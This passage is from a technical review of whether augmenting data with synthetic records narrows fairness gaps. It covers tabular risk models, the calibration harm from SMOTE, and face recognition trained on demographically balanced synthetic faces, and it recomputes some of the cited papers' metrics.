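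So even an error-free generator can lower a group's true positive rate. The new estimate is closer to group B's true risk of 30%, and the group's true positive rate falls only because the cut-off stayed at 50%. Ma, Zhang and Zhang note that this is more likely to happen to a group with a lower base rate.

### What the guarantee demands

Full balancing removes both imbalances by filling every cell to the size of the largest. The hospital would add 4,930 returning and 4,870 non-returning group B patients. That is 9,800 in all, as many as in the original example, but half of them return instead of a fifth. The theorem guarantees a reduction in the gap of at least

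$$K h - C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $h$ adds up the effects of equalising base rates, group sizes and outcomes, $K$ depends on how many true positives lie just below the cut-off and how strongly group B is represented among them, and $\varepsilon$ measures the generator's error.

For balancing to work, group B must have the lower base rate, and neither group's rate may exceed 50%. Group B must also make up a larger share of the patients with the outcome who fall just below the cut-off than of all patients with the outcome, since otherwise the higher estimates help group A as much or more. Once the base rates are equal, group B patients near the cut-off must be more likely to have the outcome than group A patients with the same record. After balancing, the model must still find at least as large a share of the patients with the outcome in group A as in group B. Checking any of this requires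 real records near the cut-off, and the hospital has only 20 returning group B patients in total.

The generator must also approximate each cell's true distribution closely. Ma, Zhang and Zhang measure its error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and weight each cell's error by the number of rows added to it. The definitions in their proof make $C$ at least $8\sqrt{2}$, or about 11. No gap can exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out once $\varepsilon$ passes 1/128. About half of the hospital's balanced table would be synthetic, so its generator would need an average error below roughly 1.6% in the two group B cells. The 20 records in one cell and 80 in the other are too few to confirm that. A poor generator may do far less damage than this worst case, but then the evidence for balancing has to come from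 experiments.

SMOTE can fail the theorem's condition on the generator completely, because its interpolated rows lie on a finite set of line segments, which have zero probability under a smooth distribution over many features. Ma, Zhang and Zhang use SMOTE in their experiments but state that it need not satisfy the condition.

Even perfect balancing can leave a gap between the groups, because it equalises the number of records in each cell but not what the records contain. If returning patients in group B have less typical records than those in group A, a single rule for both groups may still miss more of the returning patients in group B. With a good generator, the balanced model is guaranteed to be close to the best possible only when the four cells count equally. On the hospital's real patients, 99% of whom belong to group A, the unbalanced model may be more accurate.

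### Choosing how many rows to add

Since equal-sized cells may not be the best mix, Ma, Zhang and Zhang propose a search, Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA). It starts with no synthetic rows and tries changing the number in one cell at a time. For each candidate, it fits the generator and the model on part of the real data, then measures the gap and the error rate on real rows held out from both. It rejects candidates whose error rate is too far above that of the model without augmentation, picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest, and repeats. When no single change helps enough, it tries nearby combinations before stopping.

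They tested it on simulated data with 15 features, using logistic regression. The training cells held 2,000 and 3,000 rows for group A and 1,000 and 3,000 for group B, with the smaller number in each group being the positives. The results are averages over 200 runs, on test data with equal cells:

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 points | 61.9% | 0.771 |
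| Full balance, reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Full balance, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| ACASA, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% | 0.821 |

Synthetic rows narrow the gap here by about 2 points more than reweighting does. Choosing the mix adaptively matters more, because it narrows the gap by about 7 points with either method and doesn't require synthetic rows. The setting also favored balancing, because the test weighted all four cells equally and the smallest cell had 1,000 real rows.

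When the researchers cut the number of group B positives from 1,500 towards 30, the augmented models' results became unstable. The original model's gap first grew, then shrank through levelling down, with the model finding fewer true positives in both groups.

The researchers also tested on real data from COMPAS, a set of American court records, predicting from six facts about age, charge and criminal history whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Over 100 random splits, full balancing narrowed the gap between men and women. ACASA, which was allowed to lower cross-validated accuracy by at most 2.5 points, narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. Under that limit, SMOTE and a diffusion model, a neural generator that learns to turn random noise into records, ended with similar gaps. SMOTE again did better than reweighting. When the researchers tuned a separate cut-off for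 each sex, full balancing sometimes predicted worse than no augmentation, whereas ACASA improved on it.

COMPAS also shows that a higher true positive rate doesn't always help the people being flagged, since defendants may lose their freedom, whereas the hospital's patients may get extra care. If the gap closes because the model flags more women, it will probably also flag more women who would not have reoffended.

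### The damage to risk estimates

Medical statisticians had measured the inflated estimates before this theory appeared. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) studied 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour on or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The researchers predicted malignancy from age, tumour size and the number of small growths inside the tumour, training on 2,695 women and testing on the other 674. They balanced the two outcomes by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or adding synthetic malignant ones with SMOTE, and compared the resulting models with one trained on the original data.

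The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80, but their calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, differed greatly. Without balancing, the predicted log-odds were within 0.06 of correct on average. They were 1.32 too high with SMOTE and 1.50 too high with discarding. Errors of about this size are expected in theory, because balancing outcomes at this prevalence multiplies the odds by 2,177/518, which adds 1.44 to the log-odds. With the SMOTE model's average error, a woman whose true risk is 20% would get a predicted risk of 48%.

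Lowering the original model's cut-off gave the same apparent benefit as balancing, without making the model's risk estimates less accurate. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the original model found only 31% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours, while the balanced models found 69% to 75% and cleared 74% to 78%. When the researchers lowered the original model's cut-off to 19.2%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, its results fell within the same ranges.

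The inflated estimates could lead to unnecessary operations. Net benefit subtracts unnecessary treatments from necessary ones, weighting the unnecessary ones by how many a doctor would accept for each necessary one. For doctors who would treat at a risk of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, so treating nobody would have been better than following them. In simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome, the median AUC without balancing was never lower than with it.

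These experiments balanced outcomes, whereas the hospital is balancing groups. The base-rate formula suggests that group balancing inflates risk estimates less evenly. With OR = 4, the estimate doesn't change where no returning patients come from group B, but its odds quadruple where all of them do. Risk estimates would be most inflated for patients who most resemble group B's true positives, and many of these patients belong to the group the developer set out to help.

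Developers could easily overlook this. Intharah and colleagues searched 71 empirical studies of SMOTE-type methods and found none that reported a calibration measure.

### Recalibration and other repairs

A developer who has already balanced the table can try to correct the estimates afterwards. If the balancing only discarded random majority rows, it multiplied the odds by a known factor, and dividing by that factor removes the shift. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that this correction fails for SMOTE, because interpolation also changes what the rare cases look like. The developer then needs to recalibrate by fitting a correction to real outcomes. In the paper's experiments, on five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, the estimates also got steadily worse as the amount of oversampling increased.

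Recalibration often works well. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients who reach hospital late, logistic regression had a Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.180 with SMOTE and 0.122 without it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on outcomes from a second hospital lowered its score to 0.123, about the same as without SMOTE. SMOTE had made these risk estimates too low, perhaps because late arrival was the more common outcome and balancing pulls estimates towards 50%. But Intharah and colleagues describe simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair models trained with balancing, and models trained without it always had equal or better calibration.

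Group balancing is harder to undo. Its shift varies from patient to patient, so subtracting one number from every estimate would leave some risks too high and make others too low. A finer correction needs real outcomes from group B, which the hospital lacks. More fundamentally, in the idealised theory, removing the shift exactly would restore the original estimates and, with the same cut-off, the original decisions and gap.

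A hospital that wants both accurate risk estimates and a smaller gap therefore has to change its cut-offs. Ma, Zhang and Zhang suggest separate cut-offs for the two groups when the gap must stay below a fixed limit, and argue that the cut-offs need less adjustment if the data is augmented first. In their simulations, using ACASA before setting separate cut-offs generally gave better predictions than using full balancing, at a similar gap. The hospital would have to know each patient's group when it makes the decision, and would still need to recalibrate the flagged patients' risk estimates.

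### Whether newer generators do better

With only a few hundred training records, neural networks apparently generate patient records no more realistic than those SMOTE makes by interpolation, a cruder method. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) compared generators on small samples from several datasets, including a clinical one called SUPPORT2. One test trains a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The classifier could easily detect synthetic records from all four methods, scoring 0.95 for SMOTE, 0.95 for the diffusion model TabDDPM, and 0.99 for the neural generator TVAE with 200 training records, and 0.999 for CTGAN with 500.

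SMOTE matched the real data more closely on individual columns than TVAE or TabDDPM did. Its average discrepancy was 0.13, against 0.18 for TVAE and 0.59 for TabDDPM, while a second sample of real records scored 0.07. It also preserved correlations better than either. Part of this accuracy comes from staying near the original records, which is bad for privacy. An attack meant to detect whether a person was in the training data scored 0.80 against SMOTE and less than 0.60 against the two neural generators. The discrepancy and correlation scores measure realism, and a less realistic generator could in principle still help a prediction model, but the COMPAS test, where diffusion and SMOTE performed about equally, gives little reason to expect it.

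### Generators that reproduce small groups less faithfully

A generator can match a table well overall and still misrepresent the group it was meant to supplement. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons. Estimation error arises because a small group provides fewer records from which to learn each pattern. Approximation error arises when the generator is too simple for a group's patterns, so it affects groups with more complicated patterns more. The two can combine when a generator uses the whole table to infer which columns depend on each other, because the structure it infers may suit the majority.

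The first tests used artificial tables of 40,000 records, in which the researchers controlled the true patterns. When one group's share fell from 50% to 10%, every generator reproduced that group less faithfully than the other. The disparity generally grew when the smaller group also had more complicated patterns.

They then used American census records of nearly 490,000 people, about ten times as many of them white as Black. The generators, AIM and MST among them, represent a table as a graph of which columns depend on which, and MST allows only the simplest kind of graph. The table gives the average discrepancy between real and synthetic data over all pairs of columns, in percentage points, for versions without privacy protection:

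| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, a model for each group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, a model for each group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

The Black groups had about 45,000 records between them, which is a lot for a medical dataset. The shared AIM model had an error of 12 points for Black men, while a separate model trained on the same men's records had an error of 3. Most of the shared model's error therefore came from learning the wrong structure for them, not from a shortage of records.

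Fitting a separate generator to each group didn't always produce better training data, even when it made the data more faithful. Andrey and colleagues trained income predictors on the synthetic tables and measured the loss in AUC compared with training on real data. With AIM, separate models cut the loss for Black women from 1.5 points to 0.8. With MST, they doubled the loss for Black men, from 8.0 points to 16.2, although the discrepancy for that group had more than halved. Separate models also do worse when the generator adds noise to protect privacy, because the same noise distorts a small group's statistics more. Under the strongest privacy setting, AIM's loss for Black men was 2.0 points with a shared model and 2.6 with separate ones.

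This matters for the guarantee of Ma, Zhang and Zhang, which weights the generator's error in each cell according to the number of rows added there. The smallest cells need the most rows, and a generator is likely to reproduce those cells worst. Andrey and colleagues did not test neural generators, but they expect similar causes to affect them.

Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) tested neural generators on health records in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*. They replaced all the real training data with synthetic data, so their results measure the quality of the generators rather than the effect of augmentation. On a diabetes dataset of 1,879 patients, a standard classifier trained on real records was 91% accurate. Its accuracy was 88% with BayesBoost, which builds a graph of dependencies and generates more of the cases that are rare or hard to predict. It was 84% with a variational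 autoencoder, a network that compresses records and reconstructs them, and 55% with CTGAN, where the classifier's AUC of 0.50 was no better than guessing. All the neural generators ran on default settings, and tuning might have improved their results.

One example of the autoencoder's output for this dataset contained no Asian patients, the group the study set out to protect. Yet the autoencoder came closest of the five generators to equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. The fairness score depends on the trained model's errors on real test patients, and a model can do reasonably well on a group absent from its training data if that group's patterns resemble those of other groups. A good score is therefore not evidence that the generator represented the group.

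Counting the group's rows is no substitute for testing predictions either. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the intensive care records in MIMIC-III for combinations of age, sex and race with fewer than 150 patients. They brought each combination up to 150 with synthetic patients that passed two tests of realism, then trained a new generator on the enlarged table. They counted a subgroup as equitably represented if its share of the final synthetic data was within about 10% of its share of the real data. The number of such subgroups rose from 22 to 31 with CTGAN, and from 31 to 44 with MedGAN, an older medical generator.

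The method makes generators less likely to drop or inflate small groups. But it uses the real table as its standard, so a group that makes up 2% of that table counts as equitably represented at 2% of the synthetic data, even if a model trained on the real table performs poorly for that group. Salarian and colleagues leave training a prediction model on the synthetic data to future work.

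## Training face recognition on demographically balanced synthetic faces

Face recognition researchers can directly test whether training on equal numbers of people from each ethnic group makes a model equally accurate for all of them. They can generate as many synthetic people as they want and test the model on photographs of real people from several groups. So far, models trained on exactly balanced synthetic faces still make many more mistakes on African faces than on Caucasian ones, though models trained on faces from one recent generator do better.

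### How a face recognition model learns

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a photograph into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in one well-known design). To decide whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The system accepts the pair as one person if the similarity is above a threshold.

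A face recognition system's false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people that it accepts as the same person. Its false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person that it rejects. If it accepts 10 of 1,000 pairs showing different people, its false match rate is 1%, and if it rejects 50 of 1,000 pairs showing the same person, its false non-match rate is 5%. Raising the threshold, the similarity score a pair needs to be accepted, lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

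A false match can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or lead police to the wrong person, while a false non-match locks out the rightful owner. Research on synthetic faces mostly reports accuracy, which is 97% in this example and combines the two errors. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Real Faces*, a survey of 25 synthetic face datasets, that researchers should report both error rates instead of relying on accuracy. All the group results below are accuracies, so they can't show which kind of error affects a group.

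The network learns by sorting photographs of known people. Each person in the training set gets a direction in the space of vectors, and training turns each photograph's vector towards its own person's direction and away from everyone else's. CosFace, a common way to do this, gives a photograph of person $y$ the loss

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

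where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the photograph's vector and person $j$'s direction, $s$ is a scale, usually 64, and $m$ is a margin, usually 0.35. Suppose the cosine is 0.60 for the right person and 0.30 for the nearest wrong one. The photograph is already closer to the right person, but the margin cuts 0.60 to 0.25, so the loss treats it as a mistake and training keeps pushing the two people apart. The extra room helps the network separate people it has never seen. After training, the developer throws away the directions and keeps the network.

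Training a face recognition network requires many varied photographs of each person. With only one per person, the network could succeed by memorizing the photographs, and would never learn to recognize the same person across changes in light, pose or age. CASIA-WebFace, a widely used dataset, contains about 490,000 web photographs of 10,575 people, or about 47 per person.

Generators have trouble producing the right amount of variation between images of the same person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured this variation with a network trained on real faces. In the Digi2Real dataset, two images of the same synthetic person had an average similarity of 0.64, which may be too similar for a network trained on them to learn much. In GANDiffFace, the average was 0.23, and the images varied so much that the measuring network often couldn't identify which ones showed the same person. At the threshold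 where its false match and false non-match rates were equal, both were 31.5%. A synthetic dataset can therefore contain the same number of people from every group and still teach a network much less about some groups than others.

### Early hopes

Some of the first results were encouraging, but they concerned problems other than ethnic imbalance. Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018), in *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, mainly studied biases in head pose and the number of people. They rendered faces from a statistical 3D model built on 200 face scans, trained a network on them, and then continued training on real photographs. The network was 96.0% accurate on a standard test, against 94.1% with real photographs alone. With the synthetic faces and only a quarter of the real photographs, it reached 93.8%.

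Georgopoulos, Oldfield and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in Facial Datasets with Style-Based Multi-attribute Transfer*, altered the apparent age and gender of real faces to add examples of scarce combinations. In one of their datasets, only 0.5% of the faces were of people over 60. They reported that gender classifiers trained on the enlarged datasets came closer to equal opportunity, but classifying gender is much easier than telling thousands of individuals apart. In 2022, Joshi, Grimmer and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data in Human Analysis*, described rebalancing as the main reason for mixing synthetic images with real ones.

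### Three balanced datasets

Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, tested the idea on face recognition. They started with 10,000 synthetic people from each of three generators. An ethnicity classifier labelled 8,290 of the people from DCFace, a diffusion model, as Caucasian and only 252 as African. It labelled 580 people as African from IDiff-Face, another diffusion model, and 141 from ExFaceGAN, a generative adversarial network.

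The researchers balanced each dataset at 1,250 people per group, 5,000 in all. Where a group had too few, they generated more with the same pre-trained generator, using the classifier to steer it. For DCFace, about four in five of the African people were new. They trained the same kind of network on each balanced dataset, on real photographs, and on mixtures of 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic people. The balanced real photographs came from BUPT-Balancedface.

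The test was Racial Faces in-the-Wild, which has thousands of pairs of real photographs for each of four groups. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *5,000 people* | | | | |
| Balanced real | 68.1 | 71.7 | 75.4 | 74.4 |
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | 81.3 | 80.6 | 89.8 | 84.6 |
| Balanced ExFaceGAN | 58.0 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 63.7 |
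| Balanced DCFace | 70.0 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| Balanced IDiff-Face | 72.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| *10,000 people* | | | | |
| Balanced real | 72.7 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | 87.5 | 86.3 | 94.0 | 89.5 |
| Balanced real and ExFaceGAN | 73.1 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Balanced real and DCFace | 78.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Balanced real and IDiff-Face | 79.5 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 83.8 |

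When trained on equal numbers of synthetic people from each group, generated by DCFace, the network was still 12 percentage points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African ones. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of only about one point either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

Adding 5,000 synthetic people from DCFace to a training set of 5,000 real people raised accuracy on African faces, the worst-served group, by 10.5 points. Adding 5,000 more real people instead raised it by only 4.6. But DCFace also raised accuracy on Caucasian faces by 11.0 points, so the gap between the two groups grew slightly. The IDiff-Face mixture narrowed the gap from 7.3 points to 6.4.

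The gains probably came partly from the weakness of the balanced real photographs. On six standard tests, networks trained on 10,000 people averaged 83.4% accuracy with this collection and 95.4% with CASIA-WebFace. DCFace had been trained partly on CASIA-WebFace, so this was external augmentation, and the synthetic people may have carried over some of what made that dataset better. CASIA-WebFace is only about 7% African by the count that Atzori and colleagues cite, yet networks trained on it were more accurate on African faces than those trained on any of the balanced datasets.

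### A ratio that does not match its definition

Atzori and colleagues summarised fairness with two scores. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. They define the skewed error ratio as the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. For CASIA-WebFace, the error rates are 13.69% for Asian faces and 6.05% for Caucasian ones, which gives a ratio of 2.26, but their table lists 1.08. Dividing the highest accuracy by the lowest (93.95 by 86.31) gives about the listed value, and the other rows for 10,000 people also match a ratio of accuracies to within 0.01.

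The table shows what the ratios become when recomputed from the group accuracies:

| Training data, 10,000 people | Spread | Ratio as printed | Ratio of error rates | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced real | 2.72 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 72.7% |
| CASIA-WebFace, unbalanced | 2.91 | 1.08 | 2.26 | 86.3% |
| Balanced real and ExFaceGAN | 2.41 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 73.1% |
| Balanced real and DCFace | 3.06 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 78.6% |
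| Balanced real and IDiff-Face | 2.33 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 79.5% |

*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) used the same ratio on the same test and did calculate it from error rates. The ratio was 2.10 for a network of the same type trained on CASIA-WebFace with the same loss, so 2.26 is about what one would expect.

The recomputed ratios differ much more than the printed ones, which differ by at most 0.02 and so understate how much the choice of training data affects fairness. The network trained on CASIA-WebFace made more than twice as many errors on its worst group as on its best, while the one trained on balanced real faces made about a third more. The networks trained on mixtures fell between these two, so by this measure adding synthetic people never improved on balanced real data.

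However, a lower ratio isn't necessarily better for anyone. Switching from CASIA-WebFace to balanced real faces raises the error rate from 6% to 21% for Caucasian faces and from 13% to 27% for African ones. This levelling down lowers the ratio because the best-served group's error rate rises proportionally more.

The correction is also relevant to a conflict between the paper's abstract and its closing section. In the abstract, Atzori and colleagues conclude that adding balanced synthetic data left fairness unchanged or worse in nearly all mixtures, even compared with unbalanced real data. In the closing section, they conclude that such a mixture can be fairer, citing the IDiff-Face mixture, which had the lowest spread and the lowest printed ratio.

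All three mixtures have lower recomputed ratios than CASIA-WebFace, which contradicts the abstract's comparison with unbalanced data. But the IDiff-Face mixture has a higher ratio than balanced real data, so the recomputed ratios don't support the closing section's example either. The IDiff-Face mixture's low spread also did not hold in a second set of runs, which added random flips, colour changes and other distortions to the training images. Its spread rose from 2.33 to 3.34, above the 3.00 for CASIA-WebFace. The recomputed ratios kept the same order in those runs, at 1.39 for balanced real data, 1.47 to 1.64 for the mixtures and 2.23 for CASIA-WebFace.

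Neither conclusion shows the effect of balancing alone, because the experiment includes no network trained on the original, skewed versions of the synthetic datasets. Results from other experiments allow a rough comparison. *VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network trained on the skewed DCFace dataset, with 10,000 people, was 77.4% accurate on African faces and 89.2% on Caucasian ones. That gap of 11.8 points compares with 12.2 for the balanced version, which has half as many people. For IDiff-Face, Borsukiewicz and colleagues list results with a gap of 10.0 points before balancing and 9.3 after. Balancing seems to have changed these gaps very little, although the training methods and the numbers of people also differed.

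### Why equal numbers leave a gap

One possible cause is the generators' training data. Huber and colleagues applied the same ethnicity classifier to synthetic datasets and to the real photographs they were based on. It classified CASIA-WebFace as 80.5% White and the dataset from a generator trained on it as 80.2% White. It classified another real collection as 67% White and two synthetic datasets based on that collection as 70% and 71% White.

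Balancing corrects these proportions in the output, but it can't make the generator better at producing African faces. When Yeung and colleagues replaced CASIA-WebFace with DCFace images at about the same dataset size, accuracy dropped by 10.8 points on African faces and by 5 to 6 points on each of the other groups. In the survey by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, all three real datasets compared by ethnic group gave the worst results on Asian faces, whereas 10 of the 12 synthetic ones gave the worst results on African faces. Something is lost in generation that affects African faces most. Similarly, the tabular generators tested by Andrey and colleagues reproduced small groups less faithfully.

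A 2024 competition produced the same ranking. In *SDFR*, Otroshi Shahreza, Ecabert and colleagues invited teams to train face recognition on synthetic images, and every final entry did best on Caucasian faces and worst on African ones. The strongest entry scored 86.3% and 77.3%, respectively. But the entries aren't independent evidence, because all used images from IDiff-Face. A better check is DigiFace, a dataset rendered from 3D scans of 511 consenting people. A network trained on it scored 71.9% on Caucasian faces and 64.8% on African ones, so skewed web photographs can't fully explain the gap, unless the scans were skewed too.

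Synthetic faces may be less varied than real ones. If a generator was trained on few African people, the 1,250 it produces may be minor variations on a much smaller number. Some generators produce too little variety for every group. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite a finding that datasets based on one of them, DiscoFaceGAN, contain no more than 500 distinct people, though one such dataset nominally has 10,000. A network trained on near-duplicates has to separate people who look almost the same, and its training data covers little of the range of real faces in the group. Atzori and colleagues counted people per group but didn't measure how different they were from each other.

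Mistakes in the assigned ethnicity could add to this, and they matter most in the rarest group. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the other people in the original DCFace dataset as African, that would be nearly 100 people, or about two in five of the 252 with that label. Losing 1% of the Caucasian group would make little difference. The classifier that Huber and colleagues used was right for 90.9% of real faces in a balanced test.

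Estimates of the demographic makeup of whole datasets also differ. Atzori and colleagues cite a count that puts CASIA-WebFace at 63% Caucasian and 14% Asian, but Huber and colleagues got 80% and 4%. One count may be of people and the other of photographs, which could explain part of the difference.

Images of the same synthetic person can appear to show different ethnicities. Huber and colleagues checked how often images of the same person received that person's most common ethnicity label. The share was 92% in CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real photographs, but 73% in the dataset behind SynFace, a model that blends identities to get more variety. They suggest that this inconsistency might reduce bias, since SynFace had a lower error ratio between groups. But SynFace was right on only 75% of Black faces in one test, compared with 92% for the network trained on real photographs. Frequent errors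 in every group are a simpler explanation for the low ratio.

One team in the competition tried to clean up the labels by discarding images whose predicted ethnicity or gender differed from the average for that person, which left about 600,000 of a million images. Its model had the largest gap of all the final entries, 82.1% on Caucasian faces and 70.0% on African ones. Cleaning wasn't enough to close the gap, but the result doesn't show that cleaning is useless, because the team also added 400,000 images from another generator that varied only in pose.

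Generators don't cause all of the gap. When Atzori and colleagues trained on 10,000 real people in equal groups, a gap of 6.7 points remained between African and Caucasian faces. The training photographs may be worse for some groups, or the test pairs may be harder. Atzori and colleagues also cite earlier research that links errors to poor lighting and to the way networks process skin tone. Adding more people of the same kind, real or synthetic, wouldn't fix these problems.

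### VariFace

Yeung and colleagues at Sony designed their generator to address several of these problems. They trained it only on CASIA-WebFace. They used a pre-trained image model to predict each person's race and gender, then replaced each prediction with the most common label among the 50 most similar faces, because a face recognition network tends to place people of the same group close together.

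With these labels, they trained a diffusion model to produce equal numbers of people of each race and gender. To keep the people in a batch different from each other, they steered the model towards a higher Vendi score,

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the faces, scaled to sum to 1. The score works as a count of distinct faces. It is 1 for 50 copies of one face and 50 for 50 faces with nothing in common.

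A second diffusion model then made many images of each person. Its inputs included an age and a number for how closely the image should resemble that person's average, so the researchers could vary the images without listing poses and lighting. They discarded images that no longer matched the person.

The results on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, again as accuracy in percent, include a version in which the generator of new people had no race or gender labels:

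| Training data | Images | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 0.5 million | 88.2 | 87.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| VariFace without race and gender labels | 0.5 million | 86.5 | 83.7 | 93.6 | 89.1 |
| VariFace | 0.5 million | 89.0 | 87.3 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| VariFace | 1.2 million | 91.3 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 91.7 |
| VariFace | 6 million | 93.6 | 91.8 | 95.9 | 93.3 |

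The second and third rows are the best available test of demographic balancing because they share the same method and dataset size. With the labels, accuracy rose by 3.7 points on Asian faces and 2.5 on African faces, and fell by 0.6 on Caucasian faces. Balancing can therefore help when the generator makes good faces for every group. The evidence on variety is weaker. Steering by the Vendi score raised accuracy by 1.1 points on African faces but lowered it by 0.5 on Asian faces, and differences this small could be due to chance.

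VariFace is less impressive when compared with a real dataset of the same size. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 7.5 points to 5.6, but mostly because accuracy on Caucasian faces fell. The other three groups gained 0.7 points or less, which is within sampling error. At 1.2 million images, VariFace added about 3 points for African and Asian faces and 2 for Indian faces, with no loss for Caucasian faces, and at 6 million every group gained. These improvements required many more images than the real dataset contained.

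A model can learn more from synthetic faces than from the photographs used to generate them, even though a generator fitted to a dataset has been proven to add no information about a group. The proof limits what an ideal analyst could learn, but ordinary training misses much of the information in the photographs. Training on 60,000 artificial people in 100 versions each may make that information easier to learn. VariFace also used some outside information, since the model that supplied the first guesses at race and gender had been trained on other data.

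CASIA-WebFace is small by current standards, and larger real datasets still give much better results. In the competition organisers' tests, a network trained on the 4 million web photographs of WebFace-4M scored 97.6% on African faces and 99.0% on Caucasian ones. Even the lower of these scores was higher than any VariFace achieved with 6 million images. Sony has not released the VariFace images. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that Vec2Face and CemiFace, the two downloadable synthetic datasets with the best overall accuracy, were not explicitly designed to correct demographic bias.

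## Fairness measured with synthetic faces

*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a face recognition network trained on balanced synthetic people has nearly equal error rates across racial groups by one kind of fairness score, but makes far more errors than its two competitors. The first result is hard to interpret without the second, because the score tends towards its ideal value as a network gets worse.

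### Choosing a synthetic person's age, race and gender

Only the direction of a face's vector matters for recognition, so each face can be treated as a point on a sphere with many dimensions. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a generator, ID-Flow, to produce new points on this sphere. They collected the vectors of about 50,000 real faces, mostly from three image collections, and labelled each face's age, race and gender with FairFace, a public classifier. ID-Flow learned to move a random point along the shortest path on the sphere towards a real face's vector, given that face's three labels.

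To create a synthetic person, the researchers choose the labels and draw a random vector, which ID-Flow moves to a region where faces with those labels lie. An existing diffusion model, Arc2Face, then turns the resulting vector into a picture. Because the researchers choose the labels, they can ask for equal numbers of people from every group.

They measured the result by its divergence from perfectly equal shares,

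$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log(k\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people in category $i$ and $k$ is the number of categories. Equal shares give 0. With four categories, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.45, while 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% give 0.05. Averaged over age, race and gender, SynthFaces scored 0.048. FFHQ, a widely used collection of 70,000 face photographs, scored 0.449, and the synthetic dataset HyperFace scored 0.49.

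### Near-duplicates behind the even labels

Karpukhin and colleagues first generated 28,000 people and measured how closely each one resembled their nearest neighbour. They found a long tail of near-duplicates that typical datasets don't have, concentrated in combinations of labels that were rare in ID-Flow's training data. The previous section raised such near-duplicates as a possible reason why balanced datasets still work worst for African faces.

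They then filtered the dataset. They removed images with unnatural colours, used vision-language models to discard faces that had visible defects or didn't match their labels, and thinned out the near-duplicates in the affected groups. About 15,000 people remained, and the labels had become less even:

| Divergence from equal shares | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.0001 | 0.121 |
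| Race | 0.00004 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 0.000001 | 0.004 |

The first column is so close to zero that it probably counts the labels the researchers requested, whether or not the faces matched them. The second column reflects all the filters together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing near-duplicates. But Karpukhin and colleagues say they gave up some evenness to get more varied faces.

On average, the synthetic people left after filtering are about as distinct as real ones. The mean similarity between a person and their nearest neighbour fell from 0.355 to 0.295, compared with 0.305 for the real faces used in training. (The paper calls these numbers distances, but removing near-duplicates should increase distances, so they are almost certainly similarities.) An average can hide a lack of variety in a few small groups, and the researchers acknowledge that some categories remain poorly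 covered after filtering.

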